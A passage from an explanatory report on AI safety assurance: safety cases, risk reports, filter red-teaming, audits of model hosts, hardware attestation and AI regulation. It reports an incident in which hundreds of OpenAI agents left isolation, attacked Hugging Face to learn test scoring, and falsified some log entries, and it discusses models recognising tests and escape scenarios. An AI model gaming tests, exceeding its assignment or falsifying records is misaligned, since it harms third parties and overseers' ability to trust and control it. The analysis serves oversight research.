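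The essay *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* responds to such claims by arguing that proofs about the physical world can at best cover rough approximations of it over short periods. Structural engineers calculate how much load a bridge can bear, but they don't claim to have proved that the bridge will never hurt anyone. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless would require an accurate model of how it affects the human body, and biologists have nothing close to one.

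One reply in the discussion of the essay is that proponents have narrower checks in mind. For example, a synthesis machine could require proof that a sequence has passed an approved screening program. Engineers could plausibly build that, and it would stop people from bypassing the screening. But the proof would show only that the program ran and returned "pass", so a dangerous sequence that the program didn't detect would still get a valid certificate.

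The battery example has the same weakness. Suppose an attacker makes the frequency sensor report zero deviation. The monitor then accepts any correction of up to 0.1 hertz, and a hostile AI can push in the same direction as the disturbances. The real deviation can grow by 0.2 hertz a minute and pass the 0.5 hertz limit in the third minute. Every step of the proof is still correct, but $x_t$ no longer describes the grid.

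Ammann's plan includes monitoring during use, which compares observations with the world model and raises an alarm when they disagree. With a second frequency meter, monitoring would probably catch the false sensor. Monitoring works well when the system can fall back to a safe state in time. It is much less useful if the first sign of error is an outbreak, or if the system has published something that nobody can retract.

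Specifications can fail even when the world model is accurate. If the AI may also disconnect customers, it can keep the frequency perfect by cutting off a hospital. The engineers can add a rule for hospitals, but then they need one for people with ventilators at home, and so on. Ammann suggests limiting the probability of harm relative to what would happen if the AI did nothing. This avoids blaming the AI for harm caused by storms, but the choice of baseline becomes important, because an AI that fails to prevent a blackout meets the specification if doing nothing would also have led to one.

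Some disagreements are about values rather than engineering. A grid operator has to decide how much blackout risk to accept in exchange for lower bills, and who should bear that risk. Ammann treats this as an open research problem and wants methods that help the people affected deliberate over which risks are acceptable. For a chatbot that advises millions of people, "harm" would also have to include effects on beliefs and relationships, and there is no agreed specification or reliable world model for these.

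Proponents also answer that engineers can choose what they build, and one argues in a reply to the essay that they should design new systems so that their safety can be verified. This answers objections based on Rice's theorem but helps less with bodies and societies, which nobody designed. The same proponent concedes in the reply that replacing today's technology could involve "great hardship and loss of life".

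The case for proof is strongest where the specification is short and the relevant part of the world is mostly software. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* points out that if the power grid's defences were far stronger than ordinary threats justify, an AI that had escaped its developer's control might find it harder to take over. A verified firewall would block the attacks its proof covers, no matter who launched them, so its designers wouldn't have to predict the AI's plans.

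### What changes when AI writes the proofs

The effort required used to be a good reason to doubt these proposals, since expert teams spent years on verified systems such as seL4. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project, which Anthropic carried out with the formal verification company Theorem, also uncovered bugs that had gone undetected for years. Smith (2026) reported its scale in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. AI already helps to prove ordinary software correct, although one sceptic in the 2024 debate over the critical essay doubted that it would help to prove systems correct before superintelligence arrived.

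Nobody has to trust the AI that writes a proof, because a small checking program rejects any faulty step. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues that checked proofs now save money, because they let developers use code that AI writes faster than people can review it. That conclusion comes from one project by a single specialist in formal methods, and other teams may find it harder to write the specifications.

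*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) notes that proofs still depend on their specifications and assumptions, even when they take less work to produce. In Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, Mike Dodds distinguishes difficult things from those that are "merely expensive". Proofs about code increasingly look merely expensive, but defining harm for an open-ended assistant is still difficult.

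AI can also draft specifications and world models, but a proof checker cannot detect what a draft leaves out. If a model writes the battery's specification and omits the hospital, the proof will still pass. Ammann therefore expects human review to concentrate on specifications and assumptions, and proposes tools that search for counterexamples and hidden assumptions. How much of that review people can hand to AI depends on how far they can trust the AI, and the proofs were supposed to avoid relying on that trust.

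## Structured arguments that a model is safe to deploy

A developer without a formal specification of harm still has to decide whether to release a model. Engineers in other dangerous industries support such decisions with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. The evidence can include proofs, statistical bounds and attack tests, but some of it is usually expert judgement.

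### Safety cases before AI

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Rail, aviation and other industries adopted it later. In a safety case, the operator has to argue that the reactor or railway is safe, not just follow a list of rules, and keep the argument up to date until the system closes. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a case into objectives the AI system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds.

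A safety case can also give false confidence. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger that destroyed it.

### A case for a model that knows biology

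Suppose a developer wants to offer a chatbot that knows enough biology to be of some help to a person making a weapon. The top claim might be that the chance of the chatbot causing a catastrophe in the next year is below 0.1%. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable threshold and recommend lower ones for worse outcomes. The developer splits the top claim into smaller claims until there is evidence that bears directly on each:

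| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| People can reach the model only through the developer's service | Security audit of the servers that hold the weights | Someone steals the weights and runs them without the filter |
| The filter blocks serious help with a weapon | Months of attacks by paid experts | Real attackers are more skilled or more patient |
| The filter runs on all traffic | Logs and regular test messages | One product bypasses the filter |
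| Staff will notice and fix any new jailbreak within a month | Drills and monitoring of public forums | The person who finds it keeps it secret |
| The help that still gets through adds little to the risk | Trials of novices with and without the model, on harmless substitute tasks | The substitute tasks leave out the step where the model helps most |

Safety engineers call the doubts in the right-hand column defeaters. The developer can answer one with more evidence, a change to the system or a weaker claim. For example, if drills show that fixing a jailbreak takes six weeks, the developer can hire more staff, or change the fourth claim to six weeks and check whether the top claim still holds. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends that outsiders also look for defeaters, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

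### Why a developer might call a model safe

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments by their claim about the model. An inability argument is that the model can't cause the harm in any realistic setting. A control argument is that it could, but safeguards prevent it. A trustworthiness argument is that it could, but it reliably behaves as intended. For much more powerful systems, they add deference, in which people accept the judgement of trustworthy AI advisers. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) already includes Claude's review of the company's misalignment argument, though only as a supplement.

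An inability argument starts with a red team listing ways to cause the harm with an unrestricted model. The team designs proxy tasks so that a model that fails them couldn't carry out the real plans. The developer then fine-tunes the model to do the tasks, in case it has abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out, and shows that it still fails. A successful argument is very strong because it holds even if someone steals the weights or jailbreaks the model. Its weakest step is the list of plans. Outsiders may also later build software around the model that makes it more capable than it was in the tests.

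The best-known worked example is *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which concerns cyberattacks. Its top claim is that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The first supporting claim is that, even without safeguards, the system wouldn't make attackers who use conventional methods more dangerous in any realistic setting, which a developer can test with proxy tasks. The second is that the system poses no risk of new kinds of attack. This is much harder to test because nobody can write a proxy task for an attack that nobody has thought of. The template makes explicit an argument that developers were already relying on when they published capability tests. By 2026, that argument had become hard to make for the best models. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that models hacked real websites in three incidents during Anthropic's own testing.

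Once a model has a dangerous ability, the developer can no longer argue that it is safe because it lacks that ability. For misuse, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) plans to switch to an argument based on safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) gives a detailed example of such an argument. A red team estimates how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, and the developer uses that estimate to calculate how much the model adds to the risk of a large-scale attack.

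Such a calculation might start with 1,000 people a year who would try to misuse the chatbot. Without safeguards, the chatbot would raise each person's chance of carrying out an attack by one in 100,000, so the added risk would be about 1% a year. If the filter stops 95% of them, the added risk falls to 0.05%, which is within the 0.1% threshold. If someone then publishes a jailbreak that works for everyone and the developer takes a month to fix it, the risk for the year rises to about 0.13%, above the threshold. With a fix in two weeks, it would be about 0.09%. The speed of the response can therefore matter as much as the strength of the filter. The published example uses a reaction time of one month, which is labeled as an arbitrary placeholder.

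The red team's work informs only the 95% figure in this calculation. The number of would-be attackers and the help each would get are guesses informed by experts, and a tenfold error in either changes the answer tenfold.

Trustworthiness arguments are the hardest to support. The developer has to show that the model behaves well in a wide range of tests and will keep doing so in use. Clymer and colleagues point out that users may together put far more effort into finding jailbreaks than the testers did, and that some inputs may be too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use. A model might also behave well only until it has a good opportunity to misbehave. They conclude that ruling this out will probably take fundamental research advances.

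### Risk reports and system cards

Anthropic has published the most complete arguments of this type. The first was a trial run, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues' *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which came with an internal review and one by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) then covered four kinds of catastrophic risk, mainly for Claude Opus 4.6:

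| Risk | Main reasons for the rating | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| The model sabotages the organisation that uses it | No sign of dangerous goals; internal monitoring | Very low but not negligible |
| AI automates research and speeds it up dangerously | The model is far from able to do this fully | Very low |
| Someone makes a known type of chemical or biological weapon | Filters, vetting of exempt users, protection of the weights | Very low but not negligible |
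| Someone makes a new type of chemical or biological weapon | The model can't yet help enough | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic thus uses all three arguments for the same model. It relies on safeguards for known weapons because the model has extensive knowledge of biology and chemistry. For new weapons, it argues that the model is unable to help develop them. None of the four ratings is a probability, so a reader can't tell whether "very low" means one in a thousand or one in a million.

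OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly publish their evidence in system cards or model cards, which accompany a new model and report its tests. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it turned on its stronger safeguards as a precaution. In effect, OpenAI could no longer make a convincing inability argument and relied on its safeguards instead. A month later, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its early-warning level for help with biological weapons.

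These cards contain many numbers, such as scores on biology questions and the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. Deciding whether a score makes the model safe enough to release is usually a matter of judgement. A 99% refusal rate could be reassuring if each attempt needs a new jailbreak, but nearly worthless if one jailbreak works for everybody.

### The tests behind Anthropic's filters

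Anthropic's argument about known weapons depends heavily on filters called Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. A language model uses the list to generate example conversations, and Anthropic trains classifiers on these examples to check what users ask and what the model writes.

In the first bounty programme, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak. The prototype refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a more permissive version and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four got past the filter on all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. Similar effort gave a different result after the filter and the group of attackers changed.

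Later versions did better. The one that Cunningham and colleagues describe withstood 1,700 hours of attacks without a universal jailbreak, but this result is weaker than it looks. If we generously assume that real attackers are like the testers and find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate per hour, the reasoning used for random tests without a failure gives 95% confidence only that the rate is below about one in 570 hours. Attackers who spent 10,000 hours in total could still find up to 17 or 18 universal jailbreaks on average. The claim that the filter is strong enough therefore depends on few dangerous people trying that hard, and on Anthropic noticing when they succeed.

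Red-teaming cannot show that the filter is running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure of this kind, which Anthropic disclosed in its August report. The blocking classifiers did not run on the contractors' conversations from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, so the added risk may have been small. But Anthropic's February report, published during those eleven months, listed real-time classifiers first among the protections for its strongest models. In the example case above, a filter that isn't running is the defeater for the third sub-claim.

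### Putting a probability on the whole case

If every sub-claim had a probability, a developer could try to calculate one for the top claim. Barrett and colleagues tried this on a small fragment of the cyber template with seven components, all of which had to hold. The simplest method, multiplying the probabilities, required 99.3% confidence in each component to reach 95% confidence in the fragment's conclusion, since $0.993^7 \approx 0.95$. Adding up the doubt about each component gives a similar result, since seven doubts of 0.7% total about 5%. They expect such high confidence to be very hard to justify for claims about future events, and a full case has many more than seven components.

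Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the components are independent, which they rarely are. If the red team was weak, for example, several components probably fail together. With 90% confidence in each of seven components, the product is 48%, but the true figure could be between 30%, if no two ever fail together, and 90%, if they all always fail together. The developer could avoid the problem by estimating each component's probability assuming the earlier ones hold, but people find such conditional estimates difficult.

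The result also depends on how finely someone divides the argument. A developer who is 99% confident in one broad claim might split it into ten parts and assign 99% to each. The product is then about 90%, so a careful case can look weaker than a vague one even though the evidence is the same.

When several pieces of evidence support the same claim, multiplying their chances of being wrong makes the case look too strong if they can be wrong for the same reason. Suppose four checks each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model. The chance that all four miss it is 0.16% if they are independent, but still 20% if they always fail together, for example because the model recognises that it is in a test.

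Confidence in an argument is also different from the probability of safety, because a system can be safe even if the argument for it is wrong. Let $c$ be the confidence that the argument is sound, $p_1$ the chance of catastrophe if it is, and $p_2$ the chance if it isn't. The overall chance is

$$c\,p_1 + (1-c)\,p_2$$

With $c = 0.95$ and a threshold of 0.1%, $p_2$ must be below 2% even if $p_1$ is zero. The developer therefore needs a rough estimate of the risk if the argument is wrong, which the argument itself doesn't provide.

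Barrett and colleagues propose estimating the probabilities for individual components with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, read each other's reasons and revise. Their version uses language models as the experts, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. Barrett and colleagues conclude that credible numbers are very hard to obtain, but that the attempt is still worthwhile because it shows developers which doubts matter most.

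### Multiplying words

Anthropic's August report faces these difficulties without using numbers. As Mowshowitz explains, it divides the risk from misalignment into three parts: misalignment that Anthropic knows about, unknown misalignment that affects the model in most situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. The risk is then

$$\text{risk} = \sum_{i=1}^{3} P_i \times H_i \times U_i$$

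where $P_i$ is the probability that misalignment of type $i$ exists, $H_i$ the harm it would be expected to do, and $U_i$ the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Anthropic fills in the factors with phrases. Widespread unknown misalignment is "very unlikely", for example, and safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from it.

The phrase "very unlikely" rests on four lines of evidence. Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its assessment of the current models' behaviour each support calling such misalignment "unlikely". Its experiments with deliberately bad training and its review of the training it actually used each support "somewhat unlikely". Together, the four could justify the stronger phrase, but only to the extent that they don't miss the same problems. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than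 it believes.

Mowshowitz also objects to how the factors combine. If widespread misalignment exists and Anthropic doesn't know about it, the model has already escaped detection, so safeguards that depend on detection are likely to fail too. $P_i$ may be tiny, but $U_i$ is probably close to 1 in the cases that matter. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice a misbehaving model, because the company's tests had given models unintended internet access 141,006 times, including in the three website incidents. Anthropic found this only in a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI.

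The claims alone would imply a "very low" risk, but Anthropic rated the risk "low" to allow for uncertainty. Its rating in February was "very low". Mowshowitz thinks "low" is the right rating even for someone who accepts every claim.

### METR's reviews

METR has repeatedly accepted Anthropic's conclusions while rejecting some of the reasoning behind them. In its review of the February report's section on automated research, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation, and not whether AI could speed up research substantially before then. METR accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

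By August that possibility had become the main question. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, if automation is a plausible cause. According to the public August report, AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

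METR saw a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this version gave a central estimate just below two but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

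A sharp threshold is hard to apply to such uncertain measurements. In the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, though Brinsa reports that a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, and estimates under other reasonable assumptions ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was therefore a judgement call about which side of the threshold Anthropic was on. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded from it that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Shortly before Cotra's post, Anthropic had said in a securities filing only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, citing its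 overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than its observations of current ones.

How much a review can find depends on the reviewers' access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing. For the November study, METR also received internal training data and interviewed staff, but did not test the unreleased models itself. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers can see that METR disagreed with the public wording about the threshold, but they mostly have to trust METR's judgment in agreeing that the risk was low.

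## Outside verification, law and standards

METR could judge Anthropic's risk reports only from the material Anthropic gave it. Customers usually have far less information, and they often can't tell whether a company still runs the tested system. If testers certify a phone company's chatbot in March, by June the engineers may have switched to a newer model, rewritten the system prompt, loosened the filter because customers complained about refusals, and added a tool that changes people's contracts. Any of these changes can void the certificate, even though the chat window looks the same to customers.

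### Testing whether it is the same model

Many companies rent open-weight models from hosting services, which return only text. A host can save money by secretly answering some requests with a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists the likely substitutes: a smaller model from the same family, a version with less precise weights, a model from another family, or a fine-tuned variant. The fine-tuned variant may matter most for safety because further training can weaken a model's refusals.

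*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for hosts that replace only a fraction of the answers. The auditor runs a copy of the claimed model and calculates how surprising each returned answer would be if that model had written it. For the token at position $t$, let $s_t$ be the surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the token's probability. Let $H_t$ be the average surprisal the model would produce at that position, and $\sigma_t^2$ the variance. The score of the whole answer is

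$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Suppose the claimed model has a 90% chance of picking one word and a 10% chance of picking another at each of 30 positions. It picks the less likely word three times on average, with a standard deviation of 1.64. An answer with the less likely word at nine positions has a score of $(9-3)/1.64$, or about 3.7. The test counts every answer that scores above 3 as atypical.

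An honest host may run the model at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely words more common in every answer. So the auditor first finds the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch add up to roughly zero. If the answers in the example average five of the less likely words, that temperature is about 1.37 instead of 1, and an answer with nine of them gets a score of only about 2. A substitute that handles one request in ten leaves most of the batch unchanged, so its unusual answers still stand out.

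To set a limit on atypical answers, the auditor simulates honest hosts with 16 to 19 different settings. For each setting, the auditor finds the count that 95% of the simulated tests do not exceed, then uses the largest of these counts.

The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 real services that appeared honest. A test of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. The table shows how often the test detected a host that replaced 10% of the answers from the model Qwen3.8-27B.

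| Substitute | Short answers, fixed settings | Longer answers, host's default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Older Qwen3.6-27B from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
| Older Qwen3.6-27B from its developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |

The 0% detection rate is the most worrying result, and doubling the number of requests to 400 didn't raise it. The test usually caught the same older model when the outside host ran it, so the way a host runs a substitute can evidently hide it from the test.

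Two earlier tests detected nothing in a similar comparison on short answers after the researchers calibrated them to tolerate the same range of settings an honest host might use. One of them, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), assumes that the auditor knows the host's settings, which hosts seldom publish.

Any test of this kind can miss rare substitutions. If a host replaces one answer in 1,000, a batch of 200 has an 82% chance of containing no replaced answers. The auditor also needs the claimed model's weights, so anyone can check a host of open-weight models, but a customer can't check whether OpenAI or Anthropic has changed a closed one.

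*API-TAIL* deliberately tolerates changes in temperature and default system prompts, because honest hosts make them. This is the larger problem for safety certificates, which often depend on these settings. BEAVER's published bounds, for example, apply only at temperature 1. A service can pass the identity test and still run outside the conditions of its certificate. Ordinary test prompts also don't reveal whether a safety filter is on, so the auditor has to send requests that the filter should block.

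### Proving what ran on the server

Hardware attestation checks the files on the server instead of guessing from the text. A tester who certifies a system records a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the weights, the system prompt or the filter. When the service starts, a protected part of the server's processor computes a hash of the files the server loads and signs it with a secret key that the chip maker built in. A customer who checks the signature and compares the two hashes can conclude that the server loaded the certified files.

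In 2024, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found that the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 processors slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7%.

The weak point is the host's physical access to the machine, since the host is the party the customer wants to check. In 2025, academic researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract signing keys from Intel server chips with less than $1,000 of equipment. Someone with such a key can sign a false report. The customer's connection must also end inside the protected part of the processor. Otherwise, the host could attest one server and answer from another.

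A cryptographic proof of computation needs no trusted chip. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, which fixes them without revealing them. The host then sends a proof that a model with those weights produced the answer. The customer can check this proof quickly without seeing the weights.

Producing the proof takes the most computation. zkLLM, which Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang published in 2024, took just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, a service that sends a million answers a day would need more than 10,000 machines for the proofs alone.

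Spot checks would take far less computing time. The host commits to a record of every answer before the auditor chooses which ones the host must prove. If a substitute wrote 10% of the answers, 50 random checks would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one of those answers. At 15 minutes each, the proofs would take about 12 hours on one machine. If the substitute wrote only one answer in 1,000, the auditor would need about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance.

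Attestation and cryptographic proofs can link a certificate to the deployed system, but they don't make the certificate stronger, so an attested chatbot can still give harmful answers. Every update changes the system's hash, so a company that rewrites its system prompt each week needs either a new certificate each week or one that covers a range of prompts.

### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in

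In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three outside researchers learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Two came from METR and one from Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety.

About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. Many had tasks that were impossible as set, which pushed them to look for ways to cheat. They joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside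 their assignment.

A safety case based on each agent running in isolation would have relied on a false premise. Tests of single agents would also have missed much of the danger, because the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone.

However, the inquiry doesn't establish a failure rate for all the agents in the test. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and METR analysed only those that had used the message board. The share of attackers in that group, 700 out of 1,200, would therefore be a large overestimate for the whole test.

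The investigators' conclusions depended on which records OpenAI gave them. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the message board. METR then drew 100 messages at random, tried to trace each to its sender, and concluded that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. A sample of 100 can support that figure only if nearly all the traces succeed. Even 100 successes would show, at 95% confidence, only that the share was above 97%.

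The researchers had more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. This was too much to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the researchers overlooked for some time. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. METR noticed no deliberate deception by the analysis agents but wasn't confident that it would have noticed any. The evidence was also slightly unreliable, because more than 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the attacking agents had falsified. Those that METR found were small experiments and easy to spot.

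OpenAI and METR agreed in advance on seven questions. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. The researchers also couldn't run the internal model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. The missing information includes most of what a regulator would need to decide whether the next model is safe.

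OpenAI published its own account on the same day. METR had not seen it beforehand and didn't check its claims. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had still left some questions unanswered. According to The Decoder, METR proposes that AI companies log all such incidents and let outsiders investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

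### What laws and standards ask for

Levy and Perl argue that no major framework for AI regulation sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk or gives a technical method for showing that a system meets it. Most of the newer laws and standards also lack both. Levy and Perl contrast this with aviation, where regulation provides both.

| Law or standard | What it asks for | Failure rate or confidence level | Test method |
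|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Risk controls, documents, assessment before sale | None | None specified in the Act |
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework | None | The developer's own |
| California's SB 813 | Criteria for approving outside verifiers | None | Each verifier proposes its own |
| UK assurance roadmap | Growth of the assurance industry | None | None |
| NIST's evaluation statistics | Clear statistical claims | Reported uncertainty, no pass mark | Statistical models |
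| ISO/IEC 42001 | A system for managing AI | None | Audit of the organisation |
| Aviation rules | Proof that critical functions are reliable | At most $10^{-9}$ failures per hour | Detailed development standards |

Setting a target failure rate wouldn't be enough, because no practical amount of testing can confirm a rate that low. Aviation instead relies on standards such as DO-178, under which developers trace every requirement through the code to its tests. Language models have no comparable procedure, because nobody can trace a requirement such as "give no harmful advice" through billions of weights.

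The EU AI Act has the most legal force. Before selling a high-risk system, such as software for hiring or policing, providers must complete a conformity assessment. They must also keep technical documents and arrange human oversight. The legal scholar Martin Ebers, cited by Levy and Perl, finds that most providers certify themselves. The high-risk duties were mainly due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Separate rules cover general-purpose models that took more than $10^{25}$ calculations to train. Their developers must test them against attacks and document the results, but the Act sets no passing score.

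California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law defines a catastrophe partly by size, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, but it sets no limit on how likely one may be. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the reasoning behind the law: companies have most of the expertise, so the state lets them design their own precautions, requires them to disclose evidence and checks their claims. The paper also concludes that California needs a stronger supply of evaluators to check those claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar legal frameworks.

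Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to the official text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The state's Government Operations Agency then has until 1 January 2028 to set the requirements for becoming an "independent verification organization". A companion law, AB 1405, creates a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered people from carrying out certain audits from that date, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports.

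SB 813 doesn't require any developer to hire a verifier. An earlier version would have had a state commission write a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard", according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The final law leaves both out. Verifiers applying for approval instead tell the agency which benchmarks and methods they propose to use. Two approved verifiers could therefore reach different verdicts on the same model while following the law. OpenAI supported both California laws, but the software industry's trade group opposed them because it feared a patchwork of rules.

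Britain has concentrated on building an AI assurance industry. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 companies in the British market, which was worth about £1 billion in 2024, and estimates that it could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035. Independent firms are still only a small part of the market. More auditors would help, but market size is a poor measure of audit quality.

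The American standards institute NIST comes closest to a statistical method. Its 2026 publication on statistical models for AI evaluation, AI 800-3, distinguishes a model's accuracy on one fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the wider range of questions it represents. Suppose a model always gives the same answers and gets 90 of 100 questions right, so its accuracy on the benchmark is exactly 90%. If the 100 questions are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on all such questions runs from about 82% to 95%. A developer who reports only the first figure makes the evidence look more certain than it is. Following the publication is voluntary, and it does not specify what accuracy is high enough.

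Auditors certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI. They check, for example, that an organisation assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects problems. They don't certify how a model behaves, so a company can hold the certificate while its chatbot gives harmful answers. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. Starting that May, its blocking classifiers failed to run on contractors' conversations for eleven months.

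### American plans for outside testing

In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). In December, the White House and the companies agreed that each company would hire an outside safety auditor by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that control standards and board reviews are due in January, after the auditors are to be hired. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that a company that misses the December deadline faces no penalty.

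Congress is considering stronger rules, none of which is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, but they differ on who does the testing:

| Proposal | Who tests | What else it would do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Require models to meet government standards |
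| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Require approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verifiers | Set no binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would also cover models that a company uses only internally. This difference matters because OpenAI never meant to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and by then developers would probably have replaced today's models several times.

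Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) compares it to the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Its proposed name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

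According to Li (2026), writing for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the proposed standards body would support testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. Its planners haven't settled whether it should also test models itself, which a centre in the Commerce Department already does. The planners don't expect to include Meta or most developers of open models in the first round. Critics fear that the largest companies would write rules that keep smaller competitors out. Gold (2026) notes in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised Trump against the idea.

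### Who pays and who sees the evidence

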